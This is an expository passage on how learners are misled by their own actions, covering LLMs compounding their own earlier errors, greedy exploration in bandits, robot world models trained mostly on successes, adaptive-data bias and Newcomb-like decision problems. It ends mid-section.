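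Whether this is self-delusion is less clear. Everything the model needs is in the prompt, so there is no hidden prize. The hidden fact could instead be a trait of the writer. In human text, a page of wrong sums suggests a careless author, and more wrong sums are likely to follow. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the model continues its text in the most likely way and drifts towards "a personality that makes errors". The experiment shows that earlier errors cause later ones, but it doesn't test this explanation against others.

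Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer did not show the effect. In this mode, the Qwen3 models' accuracy stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, and because the models' earlier reasoning was no longer in the context, so they worked out each turn afresh. For models without such reasoning, removing the older part of the history helped, but asking them to check their earlier totals did not reliably solve the problem.

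The team also looked for similar failures in annotated records of agents that had failed at more realistic tasks. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general questions), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) resembled this effect. The category is loose, because an agent that keeps repeating a bad search may be misreading its own history or may have no better idea.

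Conversations are a more direct test, because users often explain a task bit by bit and the model starts answering too early. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) took finished conversations of this kind, deleted all the model's earlier replies, and had the same model regenerate the last answer from the user's messages.

| Task | Correct with earlier replies | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
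| Calls to software tools | 16.8% | 54.5% |
| Database queries | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| School mathematics | 60.2% | 78.0% |
| Python programs | 74.4% | 79.9% |

The user's messages are the same in both columns, so the replies must have caused the difference. The gain for Python programs could be due to chance, because that test has only 164 problems.

Zheng and colleagues then trained the model to depend less on its earlier replies. During training, the model holds a conversation as usual. At an intermediate turn, a slowly updated copy of the model receives the user's messages without the earlier replies, and training moves the model's word probabilities towards the copy's. At the last turn, the copy also receives a complete statement of the task. This raised average accuracy on tasks stated bit by bit from 52.8% to 66.1%, while accuracy on tasks stated all at once hardly changed (79.3% before,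 78.6% after). Without the training on intermediate turns, the bit-by-bit average was 61.6%, so much of the gain came from the last turn. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, is small and dates from 2024, but the method helped a Llama model of similar size about as much.

Deleting the model's replies removes more than the theory requires. Ortega and colleagues' formula for a conversation drops the reply as evidence about what the user knows or wants, but keeps it for interpreting the user's next message. For example, if a user answers "the second one", the model needs the list it has just given. In practice, models may need their earlier replies less often than one would think. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that 36.4% of users' messages in real multi-turn conversations make sense on their own. Replacing all earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange,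 often gave answers as good as those from the full history.

That work, which covered three open reasoning models and one leading model, reports that errors, invented facts and quirks of style can spread from one reply to the next. So the immunity that Sinha and colleagues found may not extend to conversations in which later turns build on earlier ones. As of November 2026, *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) still starts from the observation that a model's own earlier replies lower its average chance of answering correctly when users reveal a task gradually.

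### Training on the model's own outputs

A model trained on games it played itself is in the same position as the hockey player who learned from their own shots, so ordinary training teaches it to make interventional predictions.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock of 15 switches. Ten positions of the code were always the same and five changed from game to game. The recorded experts knew the whole code and opened the lock at the first attempt. A small model trained on these records learned the ten fixed positions, guessed the other five, and then predicted that the lock would open. They next trained the model on its own games, with failed attempts marked as failures. A measure of the gap between its predictions and the true chance of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%. The training had corrected the model's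 predictions of whether its guesses would open the lock, but it couldn't teach the model the five positions that changed each game.

In the card game, the same kind of training also improves play. The model that opens with a diamond one time in three wins all of those games and half of the others. If it repeatedly trains on its own winning games, it will open with a diamond in 1/2 of games, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to an optimal policy in any game that has finitely many steps, states and actions and ends in a win or a loss, provided the original policy sometimes tries each action in every state. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, a model that moved first and was asked to win scored 0.71, then 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games, counting a draw as half a win.

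The improvement depends on results that come from outside the model. In the padlock experiment, the lock determined which attempts had failed. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text goes back into its training data without an outside check, training will only confirm the model's biases. A user's reply can serve as a check, but a poor one if the user just repeats the assistant's claims.

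It also matters whether the data show who acted. Suppose engineers pool the 1,000 expert games and the 1,000 learner games from the table without marking which is which. In the pooled data, arm 3 is the best arm after 200 of 1,100 unpaid pulls, or 18%, which is too low for the expert and too high for the learner. Ortega and colleagues recommend using different symbols for an action and its intervened version. They compare this to the copy of each movement command that the brain is thought to send to its sensory system, which is one proposed reason why people can't tickle themselves.

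Even a learner without delusions may explore too little. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave language models a bandit with ten buttons and a history in which one button appeared repeatedly. The Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter version did so only 14% of the time, but it tended to stick with the best button it had already tried. Without such a history, it left about a third of the buttons untried after 50 rounds. Reinforcement learning on the models' own choices and reasoning made them explore more, though still not enough.

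*When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that such training can also reduce exploration. Language models trained on bandit problems, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating an expert algorithm's play, performed about as well as standard bandit algorithms on average. But they were more likely than models without this training to abandon the best arm early and never return to it.

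## Robot models trained mostly on successful actions

A learner that abandons an option stops collecting data about it. Many robot models have little data about some actions from the start, because they learn from recordings of tasks done well. The recordings may contain thousands of firm grips on a cup and hardly any loose ones. Even if no hidden factor influenced the grip, such recordings contain little information about what would happen with a loose one.

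This matters for action-conditioned world models, which take a camera image and a sequence of robot commands and generate a video of what would happen next. Engineers use these videos to test a policy without running the robot, to choose between possible actions, and to produce extra training data. If the model shows the robot lifting the cup regardless of the commands, a bad policy will pass the test.

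### Actions missing from the data

Like the clinic's records, which had no young patients on treatment A, these recordings lack coverage. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) lists reasons why coverage is often lacking. No dataset can contain every action from a continuous range, such as every possible grip force. When situations are described in detail, few cases are similar enough to compare. Other actions are missing because they would be unethical or expensive, or because nobody thought of them.

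Trying to reduce confounding can make coverage worse. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 grips in a hypothetical dataset are loose, and engineers add ten yes-or-no facts about the scene to the model's inputs in case one of them influenced the grip. These facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and at most 20 of those combinations include a loose grip, so the model has to extrapolate the effects of a loose grip in all the others.

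Researchers who study learning from fixed data measure the shortfall with a concentrability coefficient. As Rawat defines it, this is the largest value of

(how often the best policy takes action a in state s) / (how often the behaviour policy does)

over all states, actions and time steps. The amount of data that suffices to find a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to it. If the best policy always used a loose grip in some state and the recordings did so one fiftieth as often, the coefficient would be at least 50. If the recordings never did so, it would be infinite, and no algorithm could guarantee to do better than the behaviour policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the qualification "without further assumptions". One such assumption is that similar grip forces have similar results.

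This coefficient concerns only the best policy. A robot that has to act well can stay close to the recorded actions, but a world model used to test other people's policies can't be limited to those actions, because the policies may make any mistake.

### Videos of success after a bad grip

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 world model configurations show failure when the action should fail. They took recordings of successful tasks, kept the opening image, and altered the commands in one of six ways: too little grip force, early release, a slip while carrying, oscillation on contact, a tilted wrist, or overshooting the object. Models that take text instead of motor commands received a description of the mistake.

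Vision-language models then judged whether each video showed a failure. The benchmark also checks whether objects keep their shape and move plausibly, and whether the model shows the right task when the commands are normal. Its automatic judges agreed with human labels in more than 85% of held-out cases.

| Model | Input | Tasks completed with normal actions | Failures shown with failing actions |
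|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | Motor commands | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| The same, after training on one robot's recordings | Motor commands | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | Motor commands | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| The same, after training on one robot's recordings | Motor commands | 92.0% | 12.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100.0% | 35.9% |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion parameters | Text | 58.0% | 87.2% |

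All six configurations driven by motor commands showed a failure in fewer than half of the cases where they should have. Larger models were not consistently better. Yang and colleagues conclude that further training on mostly successful recordings improves a model's normal performance but does not teach it what failure looks like.

The smaller DreamDojo model supports this conclusion less strongly than the table suggests. Before the extra training, it completed only 14% of tasks even with the right commands, so some of its failures may have been due to poor general performance. The text models' test was also easier in one respect, because the instruction described the mistake in words.

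Yang and colleagues suggest that the model multiplies two factors, one for how likely a future is given the scene and one for how well it fits the action:

P(video | scene, action) ∝ P_prior(video | scene) · P_residual(video | scene, action)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of recordings of a robot trying to lift a cup end in success, or odds of 19 to 1. If the model has learned only that a loose grip makes failure four times as likely relative to success, the odds of success fall to 19 to 4, and the model still gives success a probability of 83%. A video generator that picks a likely future will therefore usually show the robot lifting the cup despite the loose grip.

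In the extreme case, the action has no influence on the prediction. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) call such predictions action-marginalized, because the model in effect averages over the actions that usually occur in the scene. They test for this by shuffling the actions between recordings. If the prediction error hardly changes, the model wasn't using the actions.

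### One action per situation

A model can ignore the action and still fit its training data perfectly. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove this for data in which each situation x occurs with only one action, π(x). Take any model f(x, a) that predicts success from the situation and the action, and define

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

The new model h doesn't take the action as an input, but it gives the same prediction as f for every recorded case, so its training error is the same. If the robot in the recordings always grips cups firmly, "the robot lifts cups" fits the recordings as well as "the robot lifts cups that it grips firmly".

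Now add a pair of cases with the same situation, one in which an action succeeded and one in which a different action failed. A model that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success, p. The usual training loss for the pair is

−log p − log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A model that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero by predicting success for one and failure for the other. Training therefore has a reason to make the model sensitive to the action.

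The result shows that the data allow a model to ignore the action, not that trained networks do so. A network may also learn about loose grips from other objects. The problem is the lack of loose grips in the data, not confounding. Even if a demonstrator chose every grip from what the camera shows, so that the model's input includes every cause of the action, the data would still contain no loose grips. Missing data also kept the hockey player from learning how injured players shoot.

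### Altering demonstrations and running them again

Xu and colleagues created such contrasting cases to repair existing world models. They took a successful demonstration, kept its commands up to a chosen moment, and altered the later ones in one of MiraBench's six ways, at several strengths. They ran the altered sequence from the same starting scene, in a simulator or on a real robot, and recorded what happened. They then trained the released models further on these replays and the original kind of data, without changing the architecture or training objective.

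Executing the commands mattered because many of the altered actions still worked. Of the 1,680 replays in Xu and colleagues' main test, 1,196 succeeded. MiraBench is scored on the assumption that its altered actions fail, so some of the predicted successes counted as errors may have been correct, depending on how strong the alterations were.

The main test used LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and the model Cosmos Policy, which gives each action sequence a value meant to reflect success. Xu and colleagues counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. They compared a model trained further on the official data with one that was also trained on 242 failed and 580 successful replays.

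| | Official data only | With altered replays |
|---|---|---|
| Failing actions predicted to succeed | 79.5% | 30.2% |
| Successful actions predicted to fail | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Chance that a random successful action gets a higher value than a random failing one | 0.495 | 0.743 |

With official data only, the model separated good actions from bad ones no better than chance. The official data already included 300 failed runs among its 2,000 records, and repeating these more often in training left the error at 78.3%. The best of four training runs with altered replays reached 30.2%, and the other three ended between 37.6% and 43.0%.

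The better detection came with more false alarms. For tilted wrists, the model predicted that 68% of successful actions would fail, up from 35%. But among replays with the same type and strength of alteration, the model's chance of ranking a successful action above a failing one rose from 0.54 to 0.71, so it had learned more than which alterations usually fail.

The results from another set of tasks, LIBERO-10, show why the first row of the table isn't enough by itself. On those tasks, the repaired model predicted success for only 2.5% of failing actions, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of successful ones. It gave almost every action a low value, so its predictions of failure are useless to a planner.

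In one experiment, Xu and colleagues also labelled all altered replays as failures, including the 580 that had worked. The model trained on these labels predicted success on the training failures even less often than the properly trained model did, but it gave successful actions an average value of only 0.147 because it had learned to assign low values to any altered action.

The altered test sequences were new, but most of the demonstrations they were based on were also in the official training data. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations outside that data. On those 53, the error fell from 28.3% to 11.3%, which is consistent with the overall result, but they came from only three demonstrations.

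Xu and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, a world model that generates video, on a task in which a physical robot arm had to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere. They compared the model's last predicted images with recordings of the real success and the real failure, and counted a prediction as optimistic if it was closer to the success. In two tests with 15 failing actions each, a model trained only on successful demonstrations was optimistic in 27 of 30 cases, while one trained with altered replays was optimistic in 10 of 30.

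People who watched the videos from the first test saw success in 8 of 15 failing cases before the repair and in none after it, while the image comparison counted 13 and 6. They didn't rate the model trained further on successes alone. Their ratings also indicate an improvement, but suggest that the 90% and the 33% are both too high.

The repaired model was also trained on 145 different recordings, while the comparison model was trained on 31, so the added variety could explain part of the gain. Adding only the 24 successful altered replays to the smaller set didn't reproduce the gain. Training on cup failures also didn't improve predictions for another task, picking up cubes.

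Better predictions haven't yet made the robot more successful at its tasks. Across four sets of LIBERO tasks, the average success rate was 96.55% with altered replays and 96.80% without. In a simulated kitchen, the robot opened a drawer in 28 of 30 attempts before training on failed and successful grasps, 17 after a short period of that training, and 26 after a longer one. Cosmos Policy also predicts which action to take, so training on failed replays can make it imitate mistakes. When Xu and colleagues removed the failed actions from the training for action prediction, the robot opened the drawer in 20 of 30 attempts after the short period. Letting the model pick the best of several proposed actions also gave no statistically established benefit.

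### Altered actions and fresh failures

Collecting ordinary failures seems simpler than altering demonstrations. To compare the two, Xu and colleagues ran the released policy 8,000 times on LIBERO-Goal and obtained 238 failures. They chose 140 of these to match, by task, 140 failures from altered demonstrations. They then used each set in a separate training run of the same length, along with the same official data and 580 successful altered replays.

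| Training data | Average value for failing actions | Average value for successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With fresh failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With altered failures | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The fresh failures lowered the values of failing and successful actions by similar amounts, so the model didn't get much better at telling them apart. The altered failures lowered the value of failing actions by 0.131 and that of successful actions by only 0.010.

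A likely reason is that a failed replay matches its original demonstration until the alteration, so any difference in outcome must come from the altered commands or from chance. Of the 140 fresh failures, 69 had a recorded success from the same task and starting position, but the actions differed from the first step. By the time something went wrong, the arm and the objects were in different places too, so a model can attribute the failure to many things besides the action that caused it.

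But the comparison also favours the altered failures in other ways. The test cases were altered demonstrations too, with the same six kinds of mistake. In the run with fresh failures, every altered sequence in the training data had succeeded, so the model may have learned that alterations are harmless. Xu and colleagues note that the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, and they don't claim that fresh failures are ineffective in general.

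Useful trials can also start from a model's own predictions. Hansen and Wang trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated where data were scarce. Their method uses the model to predict the outcomes of several action sequences, estimates how unreliable each prediction is, and executes the sequence with the least reliable prediction. One measure of unreliability is how much the predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. With 50 real trajectories, the model adapted to new environments and performed nearly as well as it did with data collected by people.

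### A learner that stops too early

An agent that learns from its own actions can try alternatives, but it may never do so if it always picks the action that looks best. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a small example. Option 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Option 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average. A greedy learner tries each option once and from then on picks the one with the higher average observed reward.

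With probability 1/4, option 2 yields nothing on its only trial. The learner's estimates are then 1/2 for option 1 and 0 for option 2, so it picks option 1. Option 1 always yields 1/2, so the estimates never change and the learner keeps picking it. After a million rounds, it has a perfect estimate for option 1 and a single unlucky observation for option 2. It loses an average of 1/4 per round compared with picking option 2.

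The learner would have corrected an estimate that was too high, because it would have kept choosing that option and getting worse results than it expected. An estimate that is too low removes the trials that could correct it. Being greedy would do no harm if the learner saw the results of both options in every round, as an investor can look up the price of shares she didn't buy.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies exactly when a greedy learner can get stuck, for problems with finitely many possible payoff patterns. It can get stuck if there is a "decoy", an alternative set of payoffs in which an option that is actually inferior would be the best, with its own average payoff unchanged. In the example, the decoy is the case where option 2 has an average payoff of zero. Option 1 would then be best, and its record of 1/2 per round would look the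 same.

Prior knowledge can rule out decoys. If the learner knew that the two average payoffs add up to 1.25, it could infer from the record of option 1 that option 2 pays 0.75. Any reasonable algorithm succeeds in such cases, so greedy learning works only where exploration is hardly needed.

The simplest remedy is to choose at random in a small share of rounds. If that share is 10%, the learner tries option 2 in about 5% of rounds even when it looks worse, and its estimate for that option moves towards 3/4. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods instead add a bonus to each option's average. In UCB1, the bonus after t rounds for an option tried n times is √(2 log t / n). This bonus grows while an option goes untried, so the learner eventually tries every option again.

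Language models often explore less than this. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model handed arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which were right 60% and 50% of the time. Over 50 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one helper within the first few rounds and stay with it, even though in many runs it was the less accurate one. In harder tasks with several cooperating models, asking the models to balance exploration and exploitation often gave worse results than picking partners at random, whereas an algorithm with an explicit bonus for uncertainty improved results. The newest of these models dates from 2025.

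### Averages that come out too low

Even a learner that doesn't get stuck will tend to underestimate its options if it favours those that have done well so far. Take two fair coins, A and B, and toss each once. The third toss goes to the coin that is ahead, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. If they tie, a random draw decides which coin gets it. The four possible openings are equally likely, and the expected average for coin A at the end is

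both heads: 1/2 · 0.75 + 1/2 · 1 = 0.875

A heads, B tails: 0.75

A tails, B heads: 0

both tails: 1/2 · 0.25 + 1/2 · 0 = 0.125

In the second line, coin A has one head and gets another toss, so its average will be 1 or 0.5, for an expected value of 0.75. In the third line, it isn't tossed again and its average stays at 0. Over all four openings, the expected average is (0.875 + 0.75 + 0 + 0.125)/4 = 0.4375. By symmetry, the same holds for coin B, so both coins look worse than they are.

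Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that an option's expected average never exceeds its true mean under two conditions. A better record must never make an option less likely to be chosen, and the results of an option that isn't chosen must not affect the choice among the others. If the number of trials also depends on the option's own results, its expected average is below its true mean. Greedy choice, greedy choice with random exploration, and common UCB methods all meet the two conditions.

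This bias isn't confounding, because the rule for the third toss depends only on the first two results, which the learner has seen, and whichever coin it picks will land heads half the time. Over 800 repeats of the game, coin A gets 800 opening tosses and about 400 extra ones. About 600 of these 1,200 tosses land heads, so pooling them gives the correct 1/2. The biased figure of 0.4375 comes from computing an average for each game and then averaging those, because a game in which coin A did badly tends to have fewer tosses of it but counts as much as any other.

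More data also affects the two errors differently. If the learner keeps trying every option, the bias of each average shrinks towards zero as trials accumulate, but the hockey coach's estimate for ordered shots would stay at 50% however many games he watched.

In *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) calculate that under UCB1, the ratio of bias to ordinary random error after T rounds falls only in proportion to 1/√(log T) for every option that isn't the single best one. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles log T, which reduces this ratio by about 30%. Statistical tests are most distorted when several options tie for best. Exploring more reduces the bias, but the learner then chooses inferior options more often.

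### Weighting by the recorded probabilities

If the learner chose partly at random and recorded the probabilities, an analyst can remove the bias by inverse-probability weighting. Each result counts in proportion to 1/e, where e is the probability that the option had of being chosen in that round. Over T rounds, the estimate for an option is

(1/T) · Σ result_t / e_t

where the sum runs over the rounds in which the learner chose that option. A result that had a 10% chance of entering the data counts ten times, standing in for the nine similar rounds that went to something else.

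In a variant of the coin game, the coin in the lead gets the extra toss with probability 90% instead of always. Coin A always gets the opening toss, which counts as one round, and the extra toss counts as another.

| First tosses of A and B | Chance that A gets the extra toss | Expected plain average for A | Expected weighted estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 50% | 0.875 | 0.75 |
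| Heads, tails | 90% | 0.775 | 0.75 |
| Tails, heads | 10% | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Tails, tails | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| All openings | | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The extra toss adds the same expected amount to the weighted estimate whatever the opening. Coin A gets the toss with probability e, half of these tosses are heads, and each head counts as 1/e, so the expected amount is e · 1/2 · 1/e = 1/2. Because e cancels, the estimate is right on average.

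In a single game, the weighted estimate can be far off. Suppose coin A starts with tails, coin B starts with heads, and coin A, against the odds, gets the extra toss and lands heads. That head counts as 10, so the estimated chance of heads is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, an impossible value. Over repeated games, weighting removes a bias of 0.05 but raises the variance from 0.185 to 0.472. With only one game to go on, the plain average would be the better choice.

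Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, show that the problem can persist in long experiments. The variance that a round contributes is roughly proportional to 1/e, where e is the probability of choosing the option, so it grows without limit as the learner gives up on that option. They propose starting from a prediction of each result, weighting only the prediction error, and giving less influence to rounds in which the option was unlikely to be chosen. The resulting estimate is slightly biased in small samples but far more stable, and ordinary confidence intervals work in large samples.

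The weights can also correct for causes that a model leaves out, as long as the recorded probabilities are the ones the policy used. In the forest with the bears, hugs of teddies earned 180 in total and had a probability of 0.9, while hugs of grizzlies earned −10 in total and had a probability of 0.1. Dividing each total by its probability gives 180/0.9 − 10/0.1 = 100 over 400 visits, which is the correct 0.25 per visit, without using the type of bear in the calculation.

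But weighting also needs coverage. UCB methods usually have no randomness, so each option has a probability of 0 or 1 in a given round. Wang and colleagues point out that weighting therefore doesn't apply to these methods, and suggest using their own formula to correct the bias directly. Robot demonstrations rarely come with recorded probabilities, and a loose grip that no demonstrator would use has a probability of zero, so someone has to try it to find out what happens.

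Even if the learner keeps exploring, its probabilities of trying some actions may shrink towards zero over time. To handle this, *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) gives later data less weight the more strongly the learner favours its preferred action. Such adjustments assume that conditions stay the same. In an example from *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026), the results of both options improve over 200 rounds, and after round 50 the leading option gets 80% of the trials. Plain inverse-probability weighting stayed unbiased, but the method of Hadad and colleagues was noticeably biased because it gives the later, better rounds more influence for the favoured option and less for the other. If a robot's gripper wears out during data collection, its later results would be worse, which could cause the opposite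 bias.

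## An environment that predicts the agent

In the earlier cases, each action had a fixed effect in each situation, and the difficulty was estimating it from data. But if someone in the environment knows how the agent tends to act and prepares for it, the effect also depends on the agent's policy, π. The transition model is then P(s′ | s, a, π), and an estimate made under one policy may be wrong under another.

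The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only a closed box or take both the closed box and an open one. The open box always contains a small prize. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts a large prize in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty. In the constructed games below, the large prize is 10, the small one is 1, and the agent plays many rounds and averages the rewards from each action.

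### A predictor that knows the policy

Suppose the predictor can read the agent's program but can't foresee its random draws. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the closed box with probability p. The two draws are independent, so the box is equally likely to be full whichever action the agent takes. The average reward is 10p for taking one box and 10p + 1 for taking both.

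| Probability of taking one box | Average for one box | Average for two boxes | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | no data | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0 | no data | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a learner plays many rounds at p = 0.9, compares the average payoff of each action, and shifts its policy slightly towards the better one. Taking two boxes averages 1 more than taking one, and this difference stays the same after every shift, so the learner drifts towards always taking two boxes and earns 1 per round. A program that always took one box would earn 10 per round.

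The learner's averages are correct interventional values. If a supervisor replaced the action after the predictor had filled the box, the rewards would still average 10p and 10p + 1. But they hold only for the current p, and the learner uses them to choose a new one. The average over all rounds is

p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 1) = 1 + 9p

Raising p by 0.1 loses 0.1 from the open box but gains 1 from the closed box, because that box is full more often. Comparing actions under a fixed policy shows only the loss.

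Pooling data from several policies gives another answer. Over 100 rounds at p = 0.9 and 100 at p = 0.1, one box earns 8.2 on average and two boxes earn 2.8. The policy is a confounder here. Recording its version with each action, as in the athlete's log, restores the advantage of 1 for two boxes, which is correct for a single action but doesn't help the learner choose a policy.

### A predictor that foresees the choice

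Suppose instead that the predictor predicts the actual choice with 90% accuracy. Taking one box then earns 0.9 · 10 = 9 on average, and taking two boxes earns 0.1 · 10 + 1 = 2, so the learner takes one box.

These averages are observational. Take 200 rounds in which the agent chooses each option half the time:

| Agent's own choice | Rounds | Closed box full | Total reward | Total if made to take one box | Total if made to take two |
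|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 100 | 90 | 900 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Two boxes | 100 | 10 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| All rounds | 200 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

If a supervisor set the action after the predictor had filled the box, one box would earn 5 on average and two boxes 6.

The argument for trusting an agent's own data depended on the random number behind an action affecting the outcome only through that action. To foresee a random choice, a predictor needs information about its source, such as the seed from which a program computes its random numbers. The seed then influences both the choice and the contents of the box, so it is a hidden common cause even if the log contains everything the policy observed. Logging the seed would reveal this confounder but leave no coverage, because the program always makes the same choice with a given seed.

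But a fixed program that always takes one box would also earn 9, and one that always takes two would earn 2. Setting the policy before the prediction is made changes both the action and the prediction, while setting the action afterwards leaves the prediction unchanged.

| Average reward for one box and for two | Predictor knows the policy | Predictor foresees the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Learned averages | 10p and 10p + 1 | 9 and 2 |
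| Supervisor sets the action after the prediction | 10p and 10p + 1 | 5 and 6 |
| Engineers fix the policy before the prediction | 10 and 1 | 9 and 2 |

So the same averaging method estimates the effect of an action in one game and the effect of a policy in the other.

A predictor may also learn from the agent's past choices. Suppose it fills the box exactly when the agent took one box in the previous round. This is an ordinary environment whose state is the last choice. Taking the open box too gains 1 now but loses 10 in the next round, so a learner that observes the state and plans ahead will take one box unless it values the next round's reward at less than a tenth of the present one. A learner that ignores the state and averages immediate rewards again estimates 10p for one box and 10p + 1 for two. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019),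 similarly expects a learner to settle on one box if the predictor learns from its choices, and on two if the predictor only analyses its source code.

### Ratifiable policies

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a Newcomblike decision process as a Markov decision process in which transitions and rewards may also depend directly on the policy. The paper studies learners that estimate a value for each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

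A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected value given that the agent follows that policy. When the predictor knows the policy, always taking two boxes is strongly ratifiable, because it earns 1 and taking one box would earn 0. Always taking one box is not strongly ratifiable, because taking both boxes would earn 11 instead of 10.

Their main theorem is that if such a learner's policy converges, and its estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to, then that policy is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. If the learner still took an inferior action, accurate estimates would show that another action was better, and the learner would change its policy. The common update rules they examined meet the accuracy condition when values are stored in a table, the environment responds continuously to the policy, the learning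 rates are suitable and the learner never stops exploring.

A learner that stops exploring some actions need only satisfy weak ratifiability, which requires all the actions it takes to have equal value. Every deterministic policy meets this requirement, so a learner that never tries taking the open box can keep taking only the closed one.

A strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but the learner may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, another standard problem, a man must be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death, who knows his policy, goes where he is likely to be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose by a fair coin toss. A learner that takes the action with the higher estimated value, except when it explores, which it does less and less often, always favours one city and so can't converge to this policy.

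Softmax learners can learn to randomize between actions, because they give actions with similar estimates similar probabilities. Their temperature parameter sets how random their choices are. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which the best policy goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3, running at least 20,000 simulations for each cooling schedule. The learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. But the team also constructed a three-action problem in which softmax learners almost surely never converge, because their updates push them away from the only ratifiable policy when they get near it.

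In another experiment, the agent played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose its moves with the same probabilities as the agent. The agent received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In the plotted runs, both kinds of learner kept changing strategy, and the one that rarely explored swung between moves in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind converges in this game.

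A learner can do well without converging. In a constructed variation on the game where the predictor knows the policy, a learner keeps an all-time average for each action, takes whichever is ahead and tries the other in 1% of rounds. If it starts with one box, its rare trials of two boxes pay about 11 and eventually lift their average above 10, so it switches. The predictor responds by leaving the box empty, and a payout of 1 soon pulls the average back down. The learner then needs about nine payouts of 11 to make up for each 1, which takes about 900 rounds. It therefore takes one box in about 99% of rounds, although always doing so isn't strongly ratifiable. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the policy never stops switching. A learner that started with two boxes would have kept favoring them.

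### Causal and evidential values

Philosophers disagree about which quantity an agent should maximise. Evidential decision theory uses the observational probability of each outcome given the action, and causal decision theory uses the interventional one. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend both to agents that act repeatedly. In their model, a hidden state can influence the agent's actions as well as its observations. With h for the history, e for the next observation and u(e) for its utility, the two values of an action are

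causal: V(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | h, do(a)) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

evidential: V(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

The last term is the value of continuing with the agent's policy. As in the back-door adjustment, the two probabilities differ only in how they weight the hidden states s. The causal value uses the weights P(s | h), and the evidential value uses P(s | h, a). If the predictor correctly predicts the choice and the agent takes each option half the time, the causal values of the two options are 5 and 6, and the evidential values are 9 and 2.

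Both values treat past actions as evidence about the hidden state, because in this model the hidden state influenced those actions. In the prize-or-frog game, the location of the prize had not influenced the learner's past actions, so the learner had to ignore them.

Everitt and colleagues also define a policy-evidential value, which counts the agent's planned future actions as evidence. They illustrate it with a parasite that makes people more likely to pet cats. An agent can pay a doctor to detect and remove the parasite, and may later meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten, treats this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent that counts only its next action as evidence goes to the doctor. Causal value does not divide into two versions in this way, because an intervention on a future action carries no evidence about the present.

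The causal value also depends on how the modeller divides uncertainty between the hidden state and chance. Two models that give identical probabilities for everything the agent can observe can still give different causal values, though they give the same evidential value. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that the evidential value is also easier to learn, since it can be estimated from records of similar agents and their results.

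### The case for each quantity

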